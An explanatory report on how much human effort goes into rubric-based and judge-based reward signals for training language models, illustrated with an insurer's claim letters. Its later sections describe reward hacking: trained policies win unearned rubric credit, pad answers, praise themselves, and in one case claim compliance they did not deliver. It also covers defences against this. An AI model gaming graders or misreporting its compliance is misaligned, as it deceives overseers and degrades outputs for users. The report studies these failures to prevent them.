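# The human effort behind automated reward signals for language models

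## What a reward signal is and where human effort enters

In reinforcement learning, a computer system makes an attempt, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward signal, and the system being trained is called the policy. Developers of large language models use this method after first training the models on existing text.

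Software now produces most of these numbers. When a task has a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with it, or run tests on the policy's code, to produce a verifiable reward. Most office work has no known answer, so a second language model usually scores it. People still have to tell that model what good work looks like, give it examples, and check whether its scores are reliable. Anyone who wants to train models for office work has reason to care how much of this effort automation removes and how much people must repeat for each new kind of work.

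### One pass through the training loop

Suppose an insurer wants a model to draft replies to claims. A customer has claimed for a burst pipe, and the adjuster (the employee who decides the claim) has agreed to pay for the ruined floor but not for the worn pipe. Settling claims is a workflow, meaning a recurring kind of work with its own inputs, steps and standard of quality. The prompt contains the customer's letter, the insurance contract and the adjuster's decision. The policy samples several draft replies from this prompt, each of which is called a rollout. A grader scores the drafts, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better drafts more likely and those of the worse drafts less likely. The loop then moves to the next prompt with a slightly different policy. Because the drafts always come from the current version of the policy (on-policy data), old scores are not enough, and the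 grader has to score new drafts throughout training.

A widely used algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced. It compares the outputs for one prompt with one another. If G drafts receive the scores r_1 to r_G, the advantage of draft i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

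where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean. Suppose four drafts score 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.50, the squared distances from it average 0.0625, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.25. The advantages come out at +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. When the grader scores only the finished draft, every token in a draft carries the draft's advantage as its weight, so a clumsy sentence in the best draft also becomes likelier. Two further terms in the algorithm keep any single update small and hold the policy near a reference copy of itself.

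The formula determines which grading errors matter. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, so a uniformly generous grader does no harm. Shrinking the gaps between scores in proportion doesn't change them either. Scores of 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465 give exactly the same advantages as the widely spread ones above. If those small gaps are noise in the grader, the noise affects the update as much as real differences in quality would. If all four drafts score the same, the standard deviation is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

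Ties are common when the grader can only pass or fail an output. If a policy passes one time in ten, a group of eight outputs is all passes or all failures with probability 0.1^8 + 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Their team, at the investment company Vanguard, then trained a small model to rewrite search queries. With pass/fail scoring, only 6.5 per cent of groups had any difference in score. A finer score, computed from the search results alone, raised the share to 41.4 per cent, but the rewritten queries found the right document among the top three results for 71.9 per cent of questions, the same as the original queries. That figure rose, to 74.0 per cent, only when the team added criteria taken from experts. The gain is small, but it separates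 two effects: a fine-grained score gives the model differences to learn from, and the human judgement in the score steers that learning in a useful direction.

People do not score the outputs themselves because there are too many. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each, so one pass over the questions requires about 9.2 million scores. At one minute per output, the reading would take more than 150,000 hours.

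### What each kind of grader takes from people

A program check takes no human time per output, but it still needs an answer or test to check against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks sources of reward by what people must keep supplying. It puts answer-matching on the lowest level, alongside hand-labelled data, because each new task needs its own answer or test. Many such answers exist for school mathematics, but none exist for the claim reply.

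A program can do part of the grading there. It can count the words, look for the claim number and compare the sum in the letter with the one in the claims system. It cannot check whether the letter explains the exclusion correctly, or whether a friendly closing sentence promises money that nobody approved. Comparing the reply with a stored model letter doesn't solve this, because a good reply may differ from it in nearly every word. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the same mixture in writing tasks, where one instruction can combine a word limit with a demand for vivid language. The program's checks are still worth keeping. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a software environment will respond to an agent, combines a language model's ratings with program checks in a nine-to-one ratio. It credits the checks with curbing reward hacking,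 which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

For everything the program cannot check, the grader that takes the least human effort is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the draft, say from 1 to 10. People write only that one instruction, so the judge has no access to the insurer's standard. The insurer might require every refusal to mention the customer's right to appeal, for example, and a bare request for a score would not include that requirement. Single judges also have other faults. *Judging the Judges* (2026) lists, among others, bias towards certain positions in a comparison, bias tied to length, and scores that vary with the random seed. If a judge favours longer drafts, training on its scores would teach the claims model to pad.

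Two additions bring the judge closer to the standard, and both require human effort. One is a reference answer, a trusted reply to the same claim that the judge can compare with the draft. The other is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, often weighted, such as "names the clause that excludes the pipe". The judge tests the draft against the list, and a rule or the judge itself turns the results into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a program check is a special case of a rubric, with a single item. They also trained medical models against each kind of judge and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The model trained with the judge alone scored 23.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 when the judge had a reference answer and 34.8 when it had the physicians' own rubrics. Since HealthBench itself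 grades by rubric, the difference between the last two scores probably slightly overstates the benefit of rubrics. This bias less easily explains the gain from adding a reference answer. The judge's reliability also remains an open problem with rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as extending reach beyond checkable domains but depending strongly on the quality of the verifier.

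A developer can train a grader on labeled examples instead of prompting a general model. The simplest is an outcome reward model, which learns from finished outputs labeled right or wrong to predict whether a new output is right. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the label covers only the final answer, so the grader isn't trained to detect errors in the reasoning. A program can supply the labels in mathematics, but at the insurer an adjuster would have to read each letter and decide whether it could go out.

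To train a preference reward model, people read pairs of drafts and pick the better one, without having to say why, and the model learns scores that fit their choices. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers draft a to draft b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the drafts' scores, so people prefer a draft that scores one point higher about 73 per cent of the time. Comparisons suit qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as tact. But *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) estimates that training the reward model takes thousands to millions of data points, collected in repeated rounds as the language model improves, and Gunjal and colleagues add that preference reward models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, as Yang and colleagues describe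 it, a language model takes people's place, either labelling the preferences that train the reward model or supplying the rewards directly.

A process reward model needs the most labels per attempt because it scores every intermediate step. If the claims model works as an agent that opens the contract, finds the exclusion, calculates the payment and then writes, a person labelling its run must give four labels instead of one for the outcome, and must follow the reasoning closely enough to judge each step. Some methods produce step labels automatically, but the best-known ones start from a known final answer.

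This order, from program check to process reward model, is rough, because a long rubric written by specialists can take far more work than a modest set of right-or-wrong labels.

### Four kinds of human effort

Somebody has to design the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, nearly ten for each. At the insurer, the equivalent work is getting experienced adjusters to write down the checks they make without thinking.

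Labelling examples is a different job, since the person judges particular outputs and doesn't have to state a general rule. The number of labels varies enormously with the use. Training a preference model may take a million labels, while Bansal and colleagues asked their experts to grade roughly 100 query rewrites on a three-point scale and explain each grade. The explanations became a four-item rubric, and an LLM judge did the rest of the scoring.

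People also curate the tasks and reference answers. They choose a representative set of claims, remove those with missing documents, and store good replies where a grader needs them. This work is easy to overlook when the creators of a public dataset have already done it. The Vanguard method is described as not needing a ground-truth answer for each query, but the search-quality part of its reward counts passages containing a "gold answer string" from the dataset, so it relied on human input beyond the 100 graded rewrites.

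People also have to check and revise the grader. Before training, the Vanguard team compared the judge's scores with expert grades that it had held back. Checking has to continue during training, because the policy changes and its outputs drift away from those used to test the grader. *DeepSeekMath* dealt with this by retraining its reward model on fresh outputs from the policy, mixed with 10 per cent of older data. This took little human effort because answer-matching supplied the labels; for claim letters, adjusters would have to read more in each round. People interviewed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, about building training tasks described the same burden in commercial work. They said that models find ways to game graders, and that preventing this takes extensive iteration on the tasks and the software around them.

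### Counting the hours, and two meanings of "scalable"

A simple account of the total human hours H for W workflows is

H = W × (setup + revisions × hours per revision) + labelled examples × hours per example

The formula is original to this report. Setup covers writing the criteria and curating tasks and reference answers for one workflow. Revisions cover repairs to the grader after somebody finds a fault. The last term covers every output that a person marks, whether to train a grader or to check one. The formula is crude because it treats all workflows as equally hard and counts an hour of a specialist's time the same as any other hour.

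The human effort does not depend on how many outputs the grader scores. The Vanguard run had about 79,000 training questions with eight rewrites for each, or about 632,000 outputs to score, and its grading relied on about 100 expert-graded pairs and the dataset's answers. Ten times as many outputs would have required more computing but no more expert time, at least while the judge stayed accurate. When developers call an automated grader scalable, their evidence usually shows that each extra output takes little additional effort to score.

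An organisation with many kinds of work also needs each extra workflow to take little human effort, which is much harder to achieve. W multiplies the whole bracket, and the number of labelled examples tends to grow with W too, because marked claim letters do little to help a grader judge whether a contract review missed a liability clause. Yang and colleagues suggest that graders applying one human standard across many tasks could reduce this effort, and some criteria, such as clear sentences, surely do apply across tasks. But when Gunjal and colleagues used the same generic list of criteria for every prompt (such as "response is concise"), the model did worse than those trained with criteria for each prompt, because the generic list missed what the particular prompt required and how answers to it usually fail.

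The Vanguard experiment used general-knowledge questions from a public dataset, so it doesn't settle how far expert effort can carry over. Its team expects the method to extend to law and medicine but hasn't tried it there. They advise revalidating the rubric whenever the domain, document collection or expert panel changes. The insurer would change all three by moving from claims to contract review.

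## How a rubric becomes a reward, and who writes and maintains it

The insurer can't feed its adjusters' checklist straight into a training algorithm, because the algorithm needs one number for each draft. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, developed Rubrics as Rewards, a widely used method for turning a checklist into that number. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, so the human effort goes into writing criteria that suit the task, then repairing them when they turn out to be wrong, incomplete or easy to exploit.

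### From a list of criteria to a score

In this method every prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion is one sentence that a judge can check without outside knowledge, and it has one of four labels: Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid). An LLM judge checks the criteria one at a time and returns 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Explicit aggregation then calculates the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

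r = sum(w_j c_j) / sum(w_j)

where c_j is the judge's verdict on criterion j and w_j is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The team set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. It phrased pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so an output earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

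Suppose the rubric for the burst-pipe letter has five criteria. The letter should state the right sum for the floor (essential), name the clause that excludes the pipe (essential), explain how to appeal (important), give a payment date (optional), and avoid promising money that the adjuster didn't approve (pitfall). The weights add up to 3.9. A draft that names the wrong clause and leaves out the date, but meets the other criteria, scores 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67.

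A draft that gets everything right except that it promises unapproved money scores 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77, so training would favour it over the draft with the wrong clause. The insurer would probably want the opposite. In a weighted sum, small merits can make up for a serious fault. To prevent this, the insurer would need somebody who knows claims to decide whether to raise the pitfall's weight or give a zero to any draft that commits it.

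In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list of criteria with its labels and gives the draft a single score from 1 to 10, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights, and this version did best overall in the experiments. But a person looking at a 6 can't see which criterion lowered the score, which makes a faulty rubric harder to repair.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. They used about 20,000 medical prompts in one set of runs and about 20,000 science prompts in another, and sampled 16 responses per prompt. In the baseline, the same judge gave a 1-to-10 score without a rubric. The implicit version beat this baseline by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These are relative gains, so 31 per cent would take a score of 20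 to about 26. The HealthBench gain may be inflated, because gpt-4o-mini also graded that test and a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have kept the advantage. GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was much smaller, largely avoids this problem because it has fixed answers.

The team also removed parts of the rubrics to find out which ones mattered, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Models trained with full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent and those trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9, so broad coverage seems to help. Removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Carefully ranking the criteria may therefore not be worth the effort, though differences this small could be noise. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls added nothing because a language model had written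 them, and predicting a policy's worst mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

### Why one rubric for every prompt did worse

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with criteria written for each prompt did better than one trained with a generic list, though writing separate criteria for every prompt takes far more work than reusing one list. The generic list had four equally weighted criteria: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and practically useful.

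One of their medical questions shows why. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give, over the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The question's own rubric contains the figure of 150, so the judge only has to check the response for it. With the generic criterion "contains correct information", the judge has to supply the safe dose itself, and might pass a response that recommends all 780. The generic rubric also makes ties likely, since its four equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria allow only five different scores.

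Specific criteria also have to be the right ones. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent when it used criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone.

Because criteria need to be specific, the human effort recurs. But experts can reuse a rubric when tasks repeat the same procedure with different facts, as much office work does. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial work, has 20 scenes, each with six tasks that share one 100-point rubric based on the professional procedure. One expert drafts the rubric, and a second checks whether it fits by applying it to all six tasks. People still have to prepare the input files and reference answers that contain the facts of each case.

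To do the same, the insurer would need one rubric for burst-pipe letters, plus the correct sum and clause for each claim, which its claims system may already hold. *FinEvo-Bench* only tests agents, so it doesn't show how well such shared rubrics would work in training. The Vanguard team's four-item rubric for search queries is an encouraging precedent, but rewriting a query is a much narrower task than settling a claim.

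### What expert rubrics cost in hours

Gunjal and colleagues avoided most of the writing by having language models draft the rubrics from reference answers. Benchmarks provide better evidence on human labour because they require fewer rubrics than training runs, and experts often write or check them.

HealthBench's physicians wrote nearly ten criteria per conversation, and other projects use more. *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers several professions, averages 17 per task, and *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and work questions, averages 19.8. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate AI research papers, has the most detailed rubrics. According to *ProfBench* (2025), a similar benchmark for science and business, they contain 8,316 items for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. The *PaperBench* team worked with the papers' own authors to decide which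 parts of a replication matter and how much weight to give each. The team acknowledges that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

Few projects report how many hours of human work they took. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) took more than 2,800 hours to produce its prompts and more than 2,500 criteria, or a little over an hour per criterion. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* help explain why a criterion can take so long to write. Experts have to specify the exact entity, figure, unit, period and tolerance, and check the facts against authoritative sources, so that the judge doesn't need to search the web. Criteria this precise can also go out of date, so if one contains an interest rate, somebody has to update it when the rate changes.

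At the *ResearchRubrics* rate of about an hour per criterion, writing rubrics by hand is impractical for most training runs. Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset alone has about 155,000 criteria, which would take some 170,000 hours, or more than 90 years for one person working full time. This estimate is probably too high, because the *ResearchRubrics* hours include writing the prompts and its tasks call for long research reports. Even if each criterion took a tenth of the time, one person would need nine years.

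Sharing a rubric across a workflow changes the amount of work required. *FinEvo-Bench* took about 1,200 person-hours for its 20 scenes, or 60 per scene, including choosing and anonymising the cases, writing reference answers and rubrics, and having a second expert review them. The 60 hours is a rough value for the setup term in the previous section's formula. An organisation with 200 workflows of similar difficulty would need 12,000 hours, about six or seven years of one person's work, before it revised anything. That is expensive but possible for a large company, provided its specialists can leave their ordinary work.

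Finding such people also takes work. Candidates for *Xpertbench* had to pass an exam in their field and then complete a trial assignment, and the project removed those whose work was weak or inconsistent. According to *ProfBench*, expert-graded benchmarks stay small partly because it is hard to recruit people such as physicists with both a doctorate and industry experience.

Criteria also need review after they are written. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. They checked, among other things, whether each criterion was professionally correct, whether a judge could assess it, and whether it would reject a valid alternative solution. The project continued to adapt tasks and select criteria afterwards without further human review,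 so the experts' checks apply only partly to the final version.

### Criteria change as people grade

A rubric's author can see some of its faults only by reading real outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes their criteria.

They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The user edits the criteria and marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine practitioners with experience building language-model products each tried it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, leaving out hashtags.

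Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

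Not all of these revisions improve the rubric. Adding a newly noticed kind of mistake makes it more complete, but a person who relaxes "all" to "most" may just be getting used to the model's failures. If adjusters read 50 letters without an appeal notice and came to think of the notice as optional, the rubric would match their latest opinion and no longer what the insurer needs. The grades can also be misleading. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

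Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. A study of nine developers in single short sessions can't establish a claim that strong, and their criteria might have settled with more practice. The team anticipates this objection and replies that people were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, so a new batch could change the criteria again.

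Later evidence supports the observation more than the explanation. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a study of domain experts and lay users, also reports that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, even when their initial criteria came from knowledge of the field. It doesn't establish whether they were discovering what they wanted or reacting to quirks of the outputs in front of them. In either case, somebody has to keep reading new outputs during training. If people were reacting to quirks, the insurer should also keep a fixed record of its requirements, so that revisions don't slowly lower the standard.

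A small amount of human input can still help. In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues chose criteria by hand and gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs. They compared it with a fully automatic system that wrote its own criteria but had labels for every output. On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, compared with 49 per cent for the automatic system's. On medical transcripts, both caught only a third. Both rejected 39 per cent of the good product descriptions, so either set of checks would have needed more human work to be a usable reward.

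### When the policy learns the wording

A rubric's flaws matter more in training than in ordinary grading. If the judge accepts a vague sentence as proof that the letter explains the exclusion, training makes vague sentences more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far this can go in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They are also a Scale AI team, and Gunjal is one of them.

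They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with two different judges. They checked the judges against a panel of three leading models, each from a different company and none used in training. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge, agreed with the panel on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92 per cent in both fields. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

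With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of the credit the policy gained between checks was unearned. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent without rising. On HealthBench, the team's outside test, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward was still rising. Gunjal and colleagues had also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is a further reason to treat their HealthBench gain with care.

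The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. In another 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related or vaguer point instead of the required one. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in almost the same proportions. Rubric writers can address the first type by splitting up criteria such as "names the excluded clause and explains how to appeal", which should make a missing part easier to detect.

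A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. The team had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original, untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

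The balance of the criteria is a plausible explanation. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every way in which an answer might be false, bloated or irrelevant. So the policy learned to include more. After training, it met 42.5 per cent of the criteria for required content, up from 27.6, but its success on the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench also give most of their weight, 76.1 per cent, to required content. A claims model trained this way might write four-page letters that contain every required element but are too long for any customer to finish.

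This part of the evidence is correlational, since the team didn't rebalance the rubrics and train again. Each setting also had only one training run, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same flaws as the judges. The panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but only on individual criteria. The preference for the original model was a judgement of overall quality, and it would be worth having physicians repeat that overall comparison.

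Some defences need no extra expert time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly removing some of the criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template can't reliably collect all the points. The method scores all drafts for the same prompt against the same reduced list, which keeps the comparison fair. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't rely on an outside judge. They have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. While training works, the gap shrinks. In every run the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop.

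Neither defence can add a missing criterion. If no item in the rubric penalises padding, removing items at random won't create one, and the warning signal doesn't show which item needs rewriting. Somebody has to read the outputs, notice what went wrong and add a criterion against it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the tricks that policies learn, and few adjusters would think to write "does not praise itself" into a rubric for claim letters before seeing it happen.

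### Judge accuracy and training results

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that the most accurate version of a judge doesn't always train the best policy. So a developer who takes the natural approach of testing several versions against trusted labels before training, and choosing the most accurate, may miss the one that would train the best policy.

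They trained two small policies (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters) on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science prompts and had a stronger model grade the results. In one comparison the judge answered true or false for each criterion, and in the other it rated from 0 to 10 how well the draft met the criterion. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models, without human labels.

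With GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable of two judges, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet they led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the ratings were more accurate in three of the four settings but led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

GRPO's dependence on differences in score helps explain the first result. Ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties between drafts in all eight settings and were more repeatable in most. A somewhat less accurate judge can therefore give more useful rewards if it still tends to rate the better draft higher. But the effects were modest. On one science test the score rose from 0.557 to 0.589, and several other differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

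Accuracy and training results sometimes moved together. When Zhang and colleagues had the judge check all the criteria in a single call, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient. Developers still have a strong reason to use single calls, because checking 16 drafts separately against each of seven or eight criteria takes about 120 calls per prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues checked each response against its whole rubric in one call, which may have added to GPT-4o-mini's errors.

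The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues mostly changed how a given judge reported its verdicts, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a much more accurate one, which clearly improved training. Accuracy also counts wrongly passing a criterion the same as wrongly failing one, although only a wrong pass gives the policy unearned reward to pursue. So to choose between two judges that agree with the adjusters equally often, the insurer would still have to train a policy briefly with each and have adjusters read the letters.

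## Rubrics written by models, and the human input they still use

Writing criteria by hand takes so long that training projects often have a language model do it. A model can list ten plausible criteria for a claim letter in a few seconds, but public text doesn't describe what a particular insurer's adjusters would reject, so the model needs some evidence of quality to work from. Depending on the method, that evidence is a trusted answer to the same prompt, pairs of answers with the better one marked, a few sample answers from other models, or little more than the prompt itself. How much human work a method saves depends largely on who has to produce this evidence and how often.

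### A trusted answer in place of a rubric author

In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, the models that wrote the rubrics (GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science) read each question with a reference answer. The team also tested how much the reference answer contributes and whether physicians write better rubrics. HealthBench suits these tests because it has physicians' criteria for its 5,000 conversations and clinician-vetted ideal answers for 4,203 of them. The team trained the same small policy in several ways on about 3,500 conversations, then tested each version on 1,000 others.

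| What the training used | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Expert answers as text to imitate, with no grader | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Judge with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

When given a reference answer, the model wrote rubrics that worked as well as the physicians'. The 1.1-point lead for the model's rubrics is probably noise, since the team gives no error bars and reports 37.2 per cent elsewhere for what looks like the same setting. Even a tie is informative, because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured the policy trained on physicians' criteria.

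The evidence for the reference is a little weaker than Gunjal and colleagues suggest. They call expert guidance crucial, and o3-mini's rubrics gained about four points from it. But when six models wrote rubrics without references, the scores ranged from 31.1 to 34.2 per cent, and the best, GPT-4o, came within a point of the physicians' rubrics. Models learn a great deal of medicine from public text, which may have made up for much of the missing reference. The insurer's rule that every refusal must mention the right to appeal is unlikely to be in that text, so a reference would probably matter more for claim letters.

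An organisation with a trusted answer for each training prompt can therefore largely do without a rubric author. An adjuster writes or approves one letter, and a model derives the criteria from it. The insurer might even be able to use finished letters from its files as the answers. Trusted answers produced the highest score in the table when rubrics were based on them, and the lowest when the model was trained to imitate them.

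But a good answer doesn't contain everything a rubric author knows. A letter that promises no extra money doesn't show that the insurer forbids such promises. The letter also has accidental features, such as a particular greeting, that a rubric writer could mistake for requirements.

A model may also accept faults that a specialist would notice. One question in the science dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". Its reference answer is a single sentence comparing two solvents. The model nevertheless wrote a criterion, labelled important, requiring the response to explain what immulcifiers do and give an example. A chemist would probably have corrected the question or discarded it. Training on this rubric rewards the policy for treating the mistaken term as real.

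The comparison also covers only one field and one seven-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI models wrote the synthetic rubrics, gave the rewards and graded the test, so the synthetic rubrics' wording may have been easier for them to apply than the physicians'. The experiment would be worth repeating with a judge from another company, on work that public text hardly covers.

### Learning criteria from preferences

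People often find it easier to pick the better of two drafts than to write an ideal one. OpenRubrics (2025) starts from such choices. A strong model reads the preferred and rejected answers and proposes criteria that distinguish them. A smaller model then learns to write similar criteria from the prompt alone, so new prompts don't need answer pairs.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, extended this work by training the rubric writer and the judge in turns, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The writer reads the prompt and produces a rubric, which the judge uses to choose between two answers. The judge earns a reward when its choice matches the preference label, plus a bonus for going through the criteria in the required format. The writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the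 judge to the right choice.

Joint training raised average accuracy on a set of preference tests to 74.8 per cent, from 70.1 for the OpenRubrics models, whose writer and judge were trained separately. Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4, presumably because an unreliable judge gives the writer misleading rewards. When the jointly trained models supplied the rewards for GRPO training, a policy's average score on instruction-following and preference tests rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for a policy trained with rewards from RM-R1, an earlier reward model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict.

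The preference labels came from public collections, which contain nothing about this insurer's claim letters. The labels are meant to teach a model how to write rubrics in general. The system picked the preferred text 63.2 per cent of the time on a test of creative and functional writing that was absent from its training data. This was the best result in the comparison, but guessing would give about 50 per cent.

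Contrasting two answers can't produce a criterion about something both omit, such as the right to appeal in a pair of letters, and more pairs may not fix this. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, by two members of the same team, raises this objection and presents an alternative called ReVeR. A stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the rubric from the instruction before it sees any answer, then scores the two answers separately. The preference label is used only afterward, to keep the examples in which the preferred answer scored higher. Of 41,388 pairs, 30,310 passed this filter, and two small models learned to imitate the teacher's rubrics and verdicts.

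Because the label is used only to filter examples, it can't distort a criterion to fit a known result, but it also can't correct the teacher. In about 8,200 of the discarded examples, the teacher ranked the pair the opposite way from the label. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but others must have recorded a judgement that the teacher lacked, and the filter discards those too. If a teacher misunderstood the insurer's standard, the filter would remove most of the examples that showed the mistake.

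ReVeR also distinguishes hard rules from graded principles, and no amount of credit for principles can make up for a broken hard rule. A letter's friendly tone and payment date would therefore not outweigh an unauthorised promise. However, all hard rules count equally, so promising unapproved money would lower the letter's score no more than naming the wrong clause would.

The same work found that rewarding a rubric writer for rubrics that led to the right choice, as Xu and colleagues did, raised preference accuracy but made the rubrics less faithful to the task. A policy trained with the most accurate of the rival pairwise systems also began asserting that it had complied, and it did worse than the untrained policy on a test of following explicit instructions. A criterion can separate two given answers by picking out a feature that merely accompanies quality, but a policy in training can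 produce that feature without the quality.

### Starting from the prompt alone

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither reference answers nor preference labels. A model writes five short rubrics, one each in the role of a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each rubric has about three to seven criteria, which the model weights from 1 to 3. Software then combines the rubrics and removes exact duplicates.

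The team argues that a single evaluator overlooks whole dimensions of quality. In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. An ordinary rubric gives the most weight to listing them all, so a confident but shallow list of famous companies scores well. The combined rubric includes a criterion for admitting that the request is impractical and setting a narrower scope.

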